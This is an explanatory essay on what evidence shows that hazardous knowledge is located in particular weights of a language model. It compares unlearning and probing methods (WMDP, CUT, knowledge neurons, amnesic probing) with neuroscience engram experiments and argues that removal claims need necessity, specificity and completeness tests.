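# Evidence standards for claiming that a model's hazardous knowledge has been located

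## What it means to say that knowledge sits in particular weights

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Whatever it can recall without a search tool comes from its weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. If a model answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, something in those numbers must account for the answer. Researchers often go further and say that a certain layer, or a few hundred neurons, holds the fact. This is a localization claim, which ties a named piece of knowledge to a named set of weights or components. Such claims matter most for hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm, for example with biological, chemical or cyber weapons, because developers would like to remove it from a model and leave the rest.

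### Weights, activations and the parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron"), and each block computes something from the current list and adds the result to it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives the two steps in a form that simplifies to

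$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

Researchers call the running state $x$ the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the state at the last token into a score for every possible next token.

An attention block consists of several attention heads. Each head draws on the current and earlier tokens and brings information from them to the current position. In "The capital of Australia is", heads can carry what the model has computed at "Australia" forward to the last word, where the answer has to appear. An MLP block, by contrast, operates only on the current position, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out. It consists of neurons, and in a simple MLP one neuron adds this to the stream:

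$$a\,w_{\text{out}}, \qquad a = f(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x).$$

The neuron compares the stream $x$ with its input weights $w_{\text{in}}$. A fixed function $f$ turns the match into a strength $a$, and the neuron adds its output weights $w_{\text{out}}$, scaled by $a$, to the stream.

The formula shows the difference between weights and activations, which matters for much of the later evidence. $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ are weights, which store information and stay the same for every input. $x$ and $a$ are activations, temporary values that carry information and that the model recomputes for each input. An experiment on activations can therefore show where information passes during one run, but showing which weights put it there takes a further step. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes that step explicit by examining heads and single neurons both as activations and as weights.

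Every block adds to the same stream, so the final state equals the starting list plus everything the heads and neurons contributed. This makes it natural to speak of separate parts, and *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for locating and editing facts, describes research on knowledge editing as having settled on this view of the transformer. The view is a simplification. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that real blocks also rescale the stream and contain other nonlinear steps. A more important complication for localization is that each later block computes from the sum of all earlier contributions, so changing one early neuron can alter what every later block computes.

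### Editing, unlearning and why a location would be useful

Knowledge editing changes weights so that a model states a different fact, such as that Australia's capital is Sydney. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Researchers use one dataset, the forget set, to specify what the model should lose and another, the retain set, to specify what it should keep. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) follows common practice for hazardous knowledge by using papers and documents on dangerous topics as the forget set and Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set.

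In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The current edition has 3,668 questions, of which 1,273 are on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Guessing scores 25%. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports that the 2026 model scored 90.0% on the biology questions with production safeguards off.

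The other test set, *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 authors invented by GPT-4. The task is to make a model trained on this set forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and keep the others, ideally until it behaves as if it had never been trained on the forgotten ones.

The two sets differ in how the knowledge got into the model. The authors described in TOFU are invented, so researchers know the only source of what the model learned about them. They can also train a second model on the retain set alone to see how a model behaves when it has never learned about those authors. WMDP offers no such control. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) notes that in one model commonly used with WMDP, the knowledge to be removed comes from general training, which includes the vast body of text from which the model first learned language. This makes a claim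 about where hazardous knowledge is located harder to check than one about an invented novelist.

People who make such a claim usually want to act on it, for example by removing the knowledge. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) uses circuit attribution, which scores a model's internal connections by their effect on its output, to remove biological, chemical and cyber knowledge. It also reports that compressing the weights to four bits each causes existing unlearning methods to fail, and it warns practitioners and policymakers who rely on unlearning for safety certification about this failure.

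A developer might also want to switch off part of a model for the public and leave it on for vetted users. Li and colleagues propose a similar arrangement with two separate models, an unlearned one for everyday users and the original for approved groups such as virology researchers. If the knowledge sat in one removable part, a single model could serve both groups.

The remaining use is auditing, in which an inspector watches the part for signs of dangerous use. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, lists features, which are patterns in the model's activations that correspond to recognizable subjects, including biological weapons, nerve agents and the engineering of viruses to spread more easily. Watching these features might well reveal that a conversation has turned to bioweapons. But such a feature marks a topic, so it could also be active on a newspaper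 report about an arms treaty, and it need not contain any steps of a laboratory protocol.

### Three claims inside the word "located"

Someone who says the fact about Canberra is located in a certain part of a model may be making any of three claims.

A readout claim is that the part holds enough information for someone who sees only its values to work out that Australia's capital is Canberra, including for wordings of the question not used to build the readout. An intervention claim is that the part causally affects whether the model expresses the fact. Switching the part off or replacing its activations changes whether the model expresses it, while the model otherwise keeps working. An editing claim is that retraining only the weights in that part can make the model answer "Sydney", even to reworded questions, without changing its answers about other capitals.

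It is easy to construct a model in which any one of these is true and the other two are false.

An observer can sometimes read information from part of a model that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. For example, the part said to hold the knowledge might be the input weights of a few neurons in a middle layer. An observer can tell from how strongly these neurons respond that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but their output goes into the residual stream in a direction that no later part of the model uses. The model therefore still answers "Canberra" when the neurons are silenced. Retraining their input weights changes which words they respond to, but not the answer.

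Now suppose a neuron responds to the word "capital" and adds a signal that the answer should be a capital city. If the part is this neuron's output weights, the intervention claim holds, because the model no longer produces "Canberra" without the neuron. But the neuron adds the same signal for France as for Australia, so nobody could read "Canberra" out of it. Updating its output weights changes the signal for every country, so the model gets Paris wrong as well as Canberra. The intervention has found a component that the model needs for many facts.

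The last case matters most for unlearning. Some neurons in a late layer are idle when the model processes the question about Australia, so an experimenter can read nothing from them and switching them off has no effect. A researcher then retrains them to respond whenever the stream contains both "Australia" and "capital", and to push the score for "Sydney" above the score for "Canberra". The edit succeeds, but the weights that produced "Canberra" are unchanged, and the old answer returns if someone later silences the retrained neurons.

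Published unlearning results can support an editing claim without supporting the other two. CUT, the method in the first version of the WMDP paper, pushes a model's activations on hazardous text toward those of a novice. Li and colleagues found that they could measure activations at just one layer and update only the weights of that layer and the two before it, which saved memory. On Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad academic exam, fell from 58.5% to 57.0%. So updating three layers can change how the model answers these questions. This doesn't show that the knowledge was in those layers before the update, and CUT doesn't assume it was. The change was also broader than the overall MMLU score suggests, since accuracy on the exam's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly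 below the rate for guessing.

The three claims may well be true of the same part of a real model, but researchers need to test this each time, because evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. A developer who wants to remove a hazard also needs to know that no usable copy of the knowledge remains elsewhere, which none of the three claims establishes. Neuroscientists have a similar problem with the engram, the lasting physical change that stores a memory, and they ask for several kinds of evidence together.

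### How large a part, and counted how

A localization claim also needs a limit on how much of the model the named part may take up, and a rule for measuring its size. Without a limit, one could name the whole model, which would pass every test of location without narrowing down where the knowledge is.

A plain transformer with 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, 32 attention heads per layer and 16,384 neurons per MLP block has about 6.4 billion weights, not counting the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back.

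| Part named in the claim | Weights in it | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 8,192 | 0.00013% |
| One attention head | 2.1 million | 0.03% |
| One MLP block | 134 million | 2.1% |
| Three whole layers | 604 million | 9.4% |
| All MLP blocks | 4.3 billion | 67% |

Saying that a fact is in the MLP blocks thus rules out a third of this model's weights. Updating three layers, as in CUT, can change about 600 million weights, so the update could succeed even if the knowledge is spread thinly across the entire network.

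The reported size of an edit can depend heavily on the counting rule. A common kind of edit, the rank-one update, multiplies two lists of numbers together to form a grid and adds the grid to a weight matrix. In the example model, it can alter all 67 million weights in the output matrix of one MLP block, yet 20,480 numbers describe it completely, so either figure is a correct measure of the edit's size.

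Shares have the same weakness in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 501.3 billion weights in total and 23.4 billion active ones. A part with 234 million weights is 1% of the active weights but less than 0.05% of the total. Features add a further complication because they are patterns of activation, not sets of weights. A single feature may spread over thousands of neurons, so naming one does not show that the knowledge is compact. The weights involved can't be counted until someone traces which ones produce the feature.

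A more testable claim would be that, in the example model, retraining the output weights of 200 named neurons in layer 17 (819,200 weights, or 0.013% of the total) changes the answer to 40 wordings of the question about Australia without changing answers about other capitals. The claim would also need to state that retraining 200 other neurons in that layer in the same way does not have this effect. Repeating the test with 50, 100 and 400 neurons would be better still, since the effect may not grow steadily with the number of neurons.

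Hazardous knowledge is even harder to place in a small set of weights, because it is rarely one fact. The biology part of WMDP covers the history of bioweapons, the reconstruction of viruses from genetic material and the design of viral vectors, which are viruses that carry genes into cells. The two hundred neurons that suffice for one capital city don't indicate how many weights all of that would take, or whether a small set of weights could hold it at all.

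## How neuroscientists establish that a memory has a physical location

The German zoologist Richard Semon coined the word "engram." In 1904 he proposed that an experience excites a set of cells and leaves a lasting change in them, and that a suitable cue can later reactivate the change and bring back the memory. He thought it hopeless to try to say what the change consisted of, given what was known at the time.

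Josselyn and Tonegawa (2020), in *Memory engrams*, keep this idea and distinguish an engram from the cells that hold it. An engram is the set of physical or chemical changes that learning causes and that persist even when the animal isn't recalling anything. Engram cells are the neurons that hold a critical part of those changes, and a single neuron can belong to several engrams. The lasting changes correspond roughly to an artificial network's weights, and the firing of the cells to its activations.

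The American psychologist Karl Lashley began looking for engrams in the 1920s. He trained rats to run a maze for food and cut out pieces of different sizes from different parts of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The rats did worse the more cortex he removed, but the location made no difference. After thirty years, he sometimes felt that "the necessary conclusion is that learning is just not possible" (quoted in Josselyn, 2010, *Continuing the search for the engram*).

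Josselyn and Tonegawa suggest two reasons for his failure. A rat can solve a well-practised maze by more than one strategy, so it may still succeed after losing one memory store, and the cortex may have been the wrong region to search. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that knowledge has no location. A multiple-choice exam could likewise fail to reveal a location in a language model if the model can reach the right option in several ways.

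Surgery on an epileptic patient known as H.M. pointed to a better region. In the 1950s the surgeon William Scoville removed large parts of H.M.'s hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of events, and he lost those from the years before the operation, but much older ones survived. The hippocampus evidently matters for remembering events, but removing so much tissue could not show which cells hold a particular memory. The survival of the oldest memories also suggested that the brain can keep some of them elsewhere.

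### Criteria for an engram

Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014), in *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, name three kinds of evidence that a biological process underlies a phenomenon. Correlation means the two occur together. Blockade means interrupting the process disrupts the phenomenon, which shows the process is necessary. Mimicry means artificially producing the process produces the phenomenon, which shows the process is sufficient.

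Neurons could pass all three tests without storing anything about any event. Most engram experiments measure memory by freezing, the motionless posture of a frightened mouse. Neurons that only make the body freeze would fire whenever the mouse remembered something frightening. Silencing them would abolish the freezing, and stimulating them would cause it.

Guan, Jiang and colleagues (2016), in *How Does the Sparse Memory "Engram" Neurons Encode the Memory*, exclude such neurons by requiring engram cells to be a small subset of the population and to be selectively activated by one distinct memory. Their other criteria largely match the earlier three, but they also expect the cells to change molecularly and functionally during learning.

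Josselyn and Tonegawa sort the evidence by method. Observational studies look for cells that are active in both learning and recall. Loss-of-function studies impair those cells, and gain-of-function studies switch them on without the usual cue. They reserve the term "mimicry" for the more ambitious goal of giving an animal the engram of an event that never happened.

The causal tests have since become part of the definition of an engram. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (Colón, Famuyide and Eisch, 2026) calls a group of active cells only an "ensemble" until experiments show that inhibiting the cells impairs recall and reactivating them causes it. Under that rule, a set of neurons in a model that activates on questions about nerve agents would not yet count as a place where the model stores knowledge.

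### Finding the same cells at recall

To compare learning with recall, researchers need a lasting mark on the cells that were active during learning. Certain genes switch on within minutes when a neuron is strongly active. Mark Mayford's laboratory engineered mice in which the switch for one of these genes also turns on a durable marker. The drug doxycycline in their food blocks the marking, so active cells are marked only while the mice are off the drug.

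In a 2007 experiment, Mayford and his colleagues marked the neurons that were active while mice learned that a tone came with a shock to the feet. Three days later they put the mice back in the training chamber and stained the brain for a second gene to see which cells were active then. In the basal amygdala, part of a region involved in fear, more neurons carried both marks than expected by chance. Josselyn adds that the number of reactivated neurons rose with the strength of the fear memory. In other experiments, unrelated stimuli did not reactivate the marked cells.

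This result excludes cells that take part in learning but not in recall, though it doesn't exclude bystanders, such as a neuron that responds to a racing heart on both occasions. The overlap is also modest, between 10% and 40% in most studies. Guan and colleagues point out that the marking window stays open for hours or days, so it also captures neurons that responded to unrelated events, which may partly explain the modest overlap.

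### Deleting the cells

Josselyn's laboratory made neurons of its choosing more likely to store a memory, which avoided the difficulty of finding the right cells. A protein called CREB makes neurons more excitable, and excitable neurons are more likely to join an engram. The researchers used a virus to raise CREB levels in a small, random share of neurons in the lateral amygdala. These neurons were about three times as likely as their neighbours to be active after fear training or testing.

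The team next killed these neurons after the mouse had learned. Mouse cells normally lack a working receptor for diphtheria toxin. The team used mice with a dormant gene for the receptor, and the virus switched that gene on in the cells it infected. An injection of toxin then killed only those cells.

*Selective erasure of a fear memory* (2009) reports that the mice lost their fear of the tone and that the loss persisted. Killing a similar number of randomly chosen neurons in the same region had no such effect, so the size of the lesion alone cannot explain the loss. The mice could still learn a new fear task, so the toxin had not destroyed their general ability to learn or to freeze.

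Necessity is often a matter of degree in later work. Miry, Li and Chen (2021), in *The Quest for the Hippocampal Memory Engram*, note that silencing some of a memory's hippocampal cells only partly impairs recall, while activating some of them can produce the full fear response. A claim of necessity is therefore incomplete unless it states how much recall was lost. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* notes that the definitions of necessity and sufficiency often shift.

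### Switching the cells on

Cells may be necessary for recall without carrying any of the memory's content. They might, for example, keep the mouse alert enough to remember anything. In *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012) tested whether stimulating the cells that had been active during one learning episode was enough to cause recall. They worked in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where only a few percent of cells respond to any one place.

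Here the marker was channelrhodopsin-2, a channel protein that makes a neuron fire under blue light. The mice first spent time in chamber A, where they hardly froze, with or without light. The researchers then opened the marking window and shocked the mice in chamber B. A day later, the mice froze in chamber A when the light came on, although they had never been shocked there.

Three control groups did not freeze in response to light:

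- Mice that visited chamber B without receiving shocks. About 6% of their dentate gyrus cells became active, as in the shocked mice, so stimulating that many cells does not cause freezing by itself.
- Mice with a fluorescent marker but no light-sensitive channel. Their behaviour excludes fear of the light.
- Mice whose marked cells came from a harmless visit to chamber A, and which later received shocks in chamber B. They had a fear memory, but the light activated the wrong cells for it.

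In a later experiment, researchers silenced a downstream region in mice during training, so the mice learned nothing. The same light stimulation then had no effect on them. The freezing therefore depended on learning and did not come from a circuit present from birth.

### Creating a memory without the event

In 2013 the same laboratory used light to make mice fear a place where nothing bad had happened. *Implanting false memories* presents the experiment with annotations. The researchers marked the cells that were active while mice explored a harmless chamber A, then activated those cells with light while giving the mice shocks in chamber B. Afterwards the mice froze in both A and B, but not in a third chamber. The fear memories of A and B were each about half as strong as an ordinary fear memory.

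In 2019, Vetere and colleagues trained mice using brain stimulation instead of any outside experience. They stimulated a small cluster of nerve endings in the smell system that responds to a particular odour, together with a pathway for either reward or aversion. When the mice later encountered the real odour, they approached or avoided it depending on which pathway the researchers had stimulated.

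Mimicry in this sense also tests a prediction. The researchers choose the content of the memory in advance, and an ordinary cue must then produce the corresponding behaviour. In the odour experiment, the response can't come from a record that a natural encounter left elsewhere in the brain, because no such encounter took place. But neither experiment shows where the new association is stored. The stimulation determines which cells fire together, and the lasting change could form in any of the connections downstream.

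### Silent engrams

Most of the tests above measure recall, and an animal can fail to recall something that its brain still holds. An experiment in Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory showed this in 2015. The researchers marked dentate gyrus cells while mice learned to fear a chamber, then immediately injected anisomycin, which blocks protein production and is known to cause amnesia. A day later the mice hardly froze in the chamber, but light on the marked cells made them freeze as much as mice that had received only salt water. The amnesic mice still showed little fear when the team returned them to the training chamber the next day.

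Josselyn and Tonegawa call this a silent engram, meaning one that direct stimulation can activate but natural cues cannot. The marked cells lacked the strengthened synapses (the connections between neurons) that learning normally produces, but they kept their preferential connections to engram cells in the next region. The laboratory interprets this to mean that the pattern of connections stores the memory, and that stronger synapses let ordinary cues retrieve it.

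In the lateral amygdala, anisomycin again silenced a fear memory, and stimulation could bring it back. When researchers added a peptide that makes cells break down more of their own protein, stimulation no longer restored the memory. The mouse ignores the cue in both conditions, so its response to the cue can't distinguish them.

Ordinary learning can produce something similar. A mouse that has learned to fear a tone gradually stops freezing if the tone is played repeatedly without a shock. The fear can return in a new place, after stress or with time. One study found that this retraining formed a separate group of cells that suppressed the original fear cells. An unlearning method that trains a model to give useless answers to dangerous questions could likewise suppress the hazardous knowledge without removing it.

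Silent engrams also weaken one conclusion from the toxin experiment. The mice stopped responding to the tone, and *Selective erasure of a fear memory* took the lasting loss of that response as a sign that the memory was permanently gone. But cells that the toxin spared, in the amygdala or elsewhere, might still have held a trace that light could revive.

### Objections to engram research

The most serious difficulty is that many places in the brain can affect a behaviour without storing the memory behind it. *The search for a hippocampal engram* gives a thought experiment. Suppose certain neurons respond to photographs of your mother, and stimulating them makes you think of her. During a phone call you learn of a connection between her and a red sports car, and afterwards the same neurons also respond to photographs of the car. You would have found a representation of your mother that the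 car can now evoke, but not the synapses that changed when you learned of the connection.

*CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace* raises the same doubt about the 2012 light experiment. The dentate gyrus cells may represent only the chamber and activate other cells in the amygdala, which store its association with the shock. Josselyn and Tonegawa largely agree. In their account, hippocampal cells store information about the place, amygdala cells store the fear associated with it, and the whole engram is a connected set of such groups across many regions. If so, the experiment's results stand but support a narrower claim, because the marked cells are only one component of a memory.

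Experiments on the synapses themselves give a better answer. In one, researchers shrank the synapses that had grown in the motor cortex while mice learned a movement, and the mice became worse at that movement but not at a similar one. In another, researchers trained rats to fear the stimulation of nerve fibres that carry sound signals into the amygdala. Light pulses that weaken synapses then removed the fear, pulses that strengthen them restored it, and the researchers could repeat the cycle. These experiments act on the stored change in the synapses, whereas the earlier ones mostly act on the firing of neurons. The results fit the consensus described in *What is memory?* that the engram is located in specific assemblies of synapses.

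Josselyn and Tonegawa concede that artificial stimulation shows what an engram can do, but not necessarily what it does in normal recall. The light used for stimulation can also change the excitability of neighbouring cells outside the engram. *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration* therefore warns against attributing improved memory to the engram cells alone.

Engrams also overlap. When mice learn two fears within about six hours, many of the same amygdala cells serve both memories, and weakening one memory weakens the other. Deleting those cells would therefore not target one memory specifically. However, Miry and colleagues cite experiments that erased one memory but spared similar memories that shared cells with it. Memories that share cells may use different synapses, so an intervention may have to target synapses rather than whole cells to affect only one memory.

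The cells that make up an engram can also change over time. In *Dynamic and selective engrams emerge with memory consolidation*, Feitosa Tomé, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simulated a hippocampus for 24 hours after learning. A large fraction of the original engram cells stopped responding to the learned stimulus, and other cells began responding to it. Experiments in mice supported the prediction that engrams change in this way. Yet in the simulation, blocking the original cells after 24 hours still prevented recall, and activating them still caused it. A set of cells can therefore pass the tests of necessity and sufficiency without being the current engram, or all of it.

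Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026), in *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, go further and reject the usual picture of an engram as a stable physical entity. They describe it as a causal motif, a pattern of causes and effects that different physical structures can realise. They compare a neuron, which can belong to several overlapping units, to a drummer who plays in both a rock band and a jazz quartet. They defend single-cell experiments as a method but doubt that such experiments can explain memory completely. If they are right, the experiments above remain sound, but it is wrong to conclude that the cells are the memory. Their argument applies less strongly to a single trained model, because its weights stay fixed between tests. It is still a reason not to assume that two models store the same knowledge in corresponding weights.

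### Counterparts in a trained network

Each kind of evidence has a counterpart in a language model. Researchers can ablate a component by setting it to zero or to an uninformative value, much as the toxin removed neurons. For a matched random control, they optimize the same intervention equally well on randomly chosen components of the same size and type.

| Criterion | Test in an animal | Counterpart in a network | Explanation it excludes |
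|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting change | Compare the synapses of marked and unmarked cells | Compare weights before and after training on the target, and after equal training on other text | The part responds to the subject but did not change when the knowledge arrived |
| Reactivation | Mark cells during learning and look for them at recall | Check that the part responds to new wordings of the question | The part plays a role in training only |
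| Necessity | Delete or silence the cells | Ablate the part and compare with a matched random control | The part is a bystander |
| Sufficiency | Stimulate the cells without the cue | Activate the part without the question, or copy its weights into a model that lacked the knowledge | Recall needs the part, but the part carries none of the content |
| Specificity | Test other memories and new learning | Test neighbouring facts and general ability | The part serves many memories |
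| Mimicry | Create a memory without the event | Write new knowledge into the part and ask about it in ordinary words | The response comes from a record that normal learning left elsewhere |

The comparison between brains and networks is imperfect in several ways, some of which favour the network. Most engram experiments control the firing of cells, which corresponds to a model's activations rather than its weights. Turning up one neuron in a model to get the answer "Canberra" is equivalent to the 2012 experiment that activated cells with light, and it likewise shows little about which weights store the fact. Experiments on synapses are a closer parallel to tests on weights.

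Neural networks are much easier to copy and inspect than brains. Josselyn's comparison needed separate groups of mice for the chosen and the random cells, whereas a researcher can test chosen and random components on identical copies of one model. Researchers can also inspect every weight and activation directly, without relying on a marking window that catches unrelated cells. A model's answers are also more specific than freezing, which indicates that a mouse is afraid but not what it fears. A model has to produce a particular answer, such as "Canberra" rather than another city.

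Retraining a network is also easier, which weakens some evidence. The 2013 experiment relied on the mouse's own ability to learn to create a false memory, whereas a researcher can directly adjust chosen weights in a network until the model gives the desired answer. This may work even with neurons that were inactive for the original fact, as in the "Sydney" example. Successfully writing a fact to one part of a network is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored there, unless the same effort fails on randomly chosen parts.

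A model that picks up hazardous knowledge during general training also doesn't learn it at one identifiable moment. A mouse can acquire a lasting fear from one pairing of a tone and a shock, so experimenters know when to mark the cells.

### Why removal also requires completeness

Engram researchers usually look for parts of a memory and expect other parts to exist. Someone who claims to have removed hazardous knowledge from a model must also show completeness, meaning that no usable copy remains outside the named part.

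A set of weights can be necessary for an answer without being the only place the model stores the fact. Suppose a model uses one set of weights to answer "What is the capital of Australia?" in English and another to answer it in French. Ablating the first set makes the English answer fail, so that set is necessary for the English question, but the model can still answer "Canberra" when asked in French. If both sets could answer the English question, ablating either one alone would change nothing, so neither would pass a test of necessity even though both store the fact.

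The brain can hold a second trace of a memory that ordinary recall does not reveal. Josselyn and Tonegawa describe mice in which training left engram cells in both the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Two days later, returning the mice to the training chamber reactivated the hippocampal cells but not the prefrontal ones. By about two weeks, the reverse was true. Yet stimulating the prefrontal cells in the early period also produced recall. A team that silenced the hippocampal cells on the second day and saw no freezing could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the memory was gone.

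The difference can be put in symbols. Let $M$ be a model, $M_{-P}$ the same model without part $P$, and $B$ a comparable model that never had the target data in its training. Let $R(M,c)$ be the share of target questions that $M$ answers correctly when someone uses method $c$ to get the answers. Necessity concerns the ordinary method $c_0$, which is simply to ask:

$$R(M_{-P},c_0) \ll R(M,c_0).$$

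Completeness concerns every method in a set $C$ that a determined person might use:

$$\max_{c\in C}\,[R(M_{-P},c)-R(B,c)] \approx 0.$$

The set of methods could include rewording, translation, changes to activations and the brief further training that relearning tests use. Comparison with $B$ matters because some methods supply knowledge themselves, so they would also improve a model that never learned the subject. The maximum matters because one working method is enough to recover the hazard. For the same reason, one success can disprove completeness, but failures can support it only for the methods tried.

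## Evidence from reading a model: probes, attribution scores and decoded weights

In the mouse experiments, a marker gene showed which cells were active during learning, and researchers then deleted or stimulated those cells. Someone looking for a fact in a language model also needs candidates to test, since even a small model has tens of thousands of neurons. Researchers commonly find candidates by training a small classifier on the model's activations, scoring each neuron by its influence on the right answer, or translating weights directly into words.

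### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. To build one for nerve agents, a researcher could label passages by whether they describe a nerve agent, run the model on them and save the residual stream $x$ at one layer. The researcher then trains a linear probe by fitting a list of numbers $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ is high for passages that describe a nerve agent and low for the rest. The model's weights stay fixed. The researcher measures the probe's accuracy on passages not used to train it.

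A probe's high accuracy at a layer supports the claim that the knowledge can be read from that layer's activations, but not that the layer's weights store it. A probe at layer 20 can succeed by using information that layer 5 produced or that was in the prompt.

The probe may also have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which a probe could learn only by memorizing it. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. They call the gap between the two scores selectivity. Comparing layers by selectivity instead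 of accuracy can change where the information appears to be. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, presents the same baseline, and researchers adapt it to test for the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which of a model's intermediate states would lead to a correct answer if copied into another run. Later states succeed less often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers studied did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

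Testing a probe with random labels doesn't show whether it tracks the target or something that accompanies it. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, trained probes to detect whether a restaurant review was positive about the service, using reviews in which opinions of the service and the food agreed 90% of the time. Rewriting only the remarks about food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service, among the probes on one model that statistically tied for the best accuracy. A placebo edit, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, barely moved the score. Training on reviews in which the two opinions were unrelated removed most of the effect of the food edits.

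A probe meant to detect hazardous knowledge could easily detect technical style instead. If a researcher trained it on dangerous biology papers and ordinary Wikipedia articles, it could separate them perfectly by style alone. To prevent this, the negative examples would have to include equally technical papers on harmless biology.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

Even a well-controlled probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe recovers. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on one task, a probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 74% of the trials the model got wrong.

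Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed information from a model to test whether the model used it. They trained a linear probe on the final layer of BERT, which predicts words from the text on both sides, and deleted the directions in the activations that the probe relied on. They repeated both steps until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. They then checked how well BERT still predicted words, and compared the result with deleting the same number of random directions.

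| Information removed | Probe accuracy before removal | BERT's accuracy before | After removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT's final step evidently uses parts of speech but not the starts of phrases, although a probe could read both. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries earlier, in which case the model would use the information in a different place from where it is easy to read. The last row shows why the comparison with random deletion matters. Removing grammatical relations did severe damage, but it meant deleting 738 of the 768 directions, and deleting that many at random did nearly as much. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not predict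 how much BERT relied on the information.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap within a single probe, which predicts whether Google's open model Gemma-2-9B will call a statement true or false. They ranked features by their weight in the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Ablating 16 features that ranked high in both changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that only the probe weighted heavily and 1% for 16 random features. The probe-only features thus had some effect on the model, but mainly affected the probe's own score. A probe's accuracy alone is therefore a weak reason for choosing where to intervene, such as which attention heads to target when trying to make a model more truthful.

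### Attribution scores and knowledge neurons

An attribution score estimates how much a neuron contributes to an answer. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used such scores to look for individual facts in BERT, which has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each. They gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". Let $P(a)$ be the probability of the right answer when one neuron's activation is held at $a$, and let $\bar a$ be its normal value. The neuron's score is

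$$\text{Attr} = \bar a \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar a)}{\partial a}\, d\alpha .$$

In words, the method turns the neuron up gradually from zero to its normal value and adds up how much the probability responds along the way. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps. This technique, integrated gradients, originally scored a model's inputs. They then selected neurons for each fact as follows:

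1. Write several differently worded prompts for the fact (about nine on average).
2. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score.
3. Keep only neurons that pass for more than 70% of the prompts.
4. Raise or lower the 70% in steps of five points until facts of that type have between two and five neurons on average.

The procedure found about four "knowledge neurons" per fact. Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, and facts of different types shared almost none. Setting the activations of a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. When the same procedure selected neurons by activation alone, these changes had almost no effect. On new text from the web, the knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 when the text mentioned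 both parts of the fact and 0.019 when it mentioned only the first.

These findings are weaker evidence of location than they look. The small number of neurons is not a discovery, because step 4 adjusts the threshold until the number is small. The suppression result is also close to what the selection guarantees. If only the one neuron varies, as in the formula, the integral works out exactly to

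$$\text{Attr} = P(\bar a) - P(0),$$

which is the drop in probability from setting that neuron to zero. Dai and colleagues thus chose neurons whose removal hurts the answer and then found that removing them hurts the answer. The web text is more independent evidence, since the neurons were not selected on it.

They also tried to edit facts by changing the output weights of each fact's neurons, subtracting the numbers that represent the old answer and adding a multiple of those for a new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, but never when they edited random neurons in the same way. But many of the random neurons were probably nearly inactive on the prompt, so changing their output weights would have had little effect. A fairer control would use neurons that were just as active but had low attribution scores.

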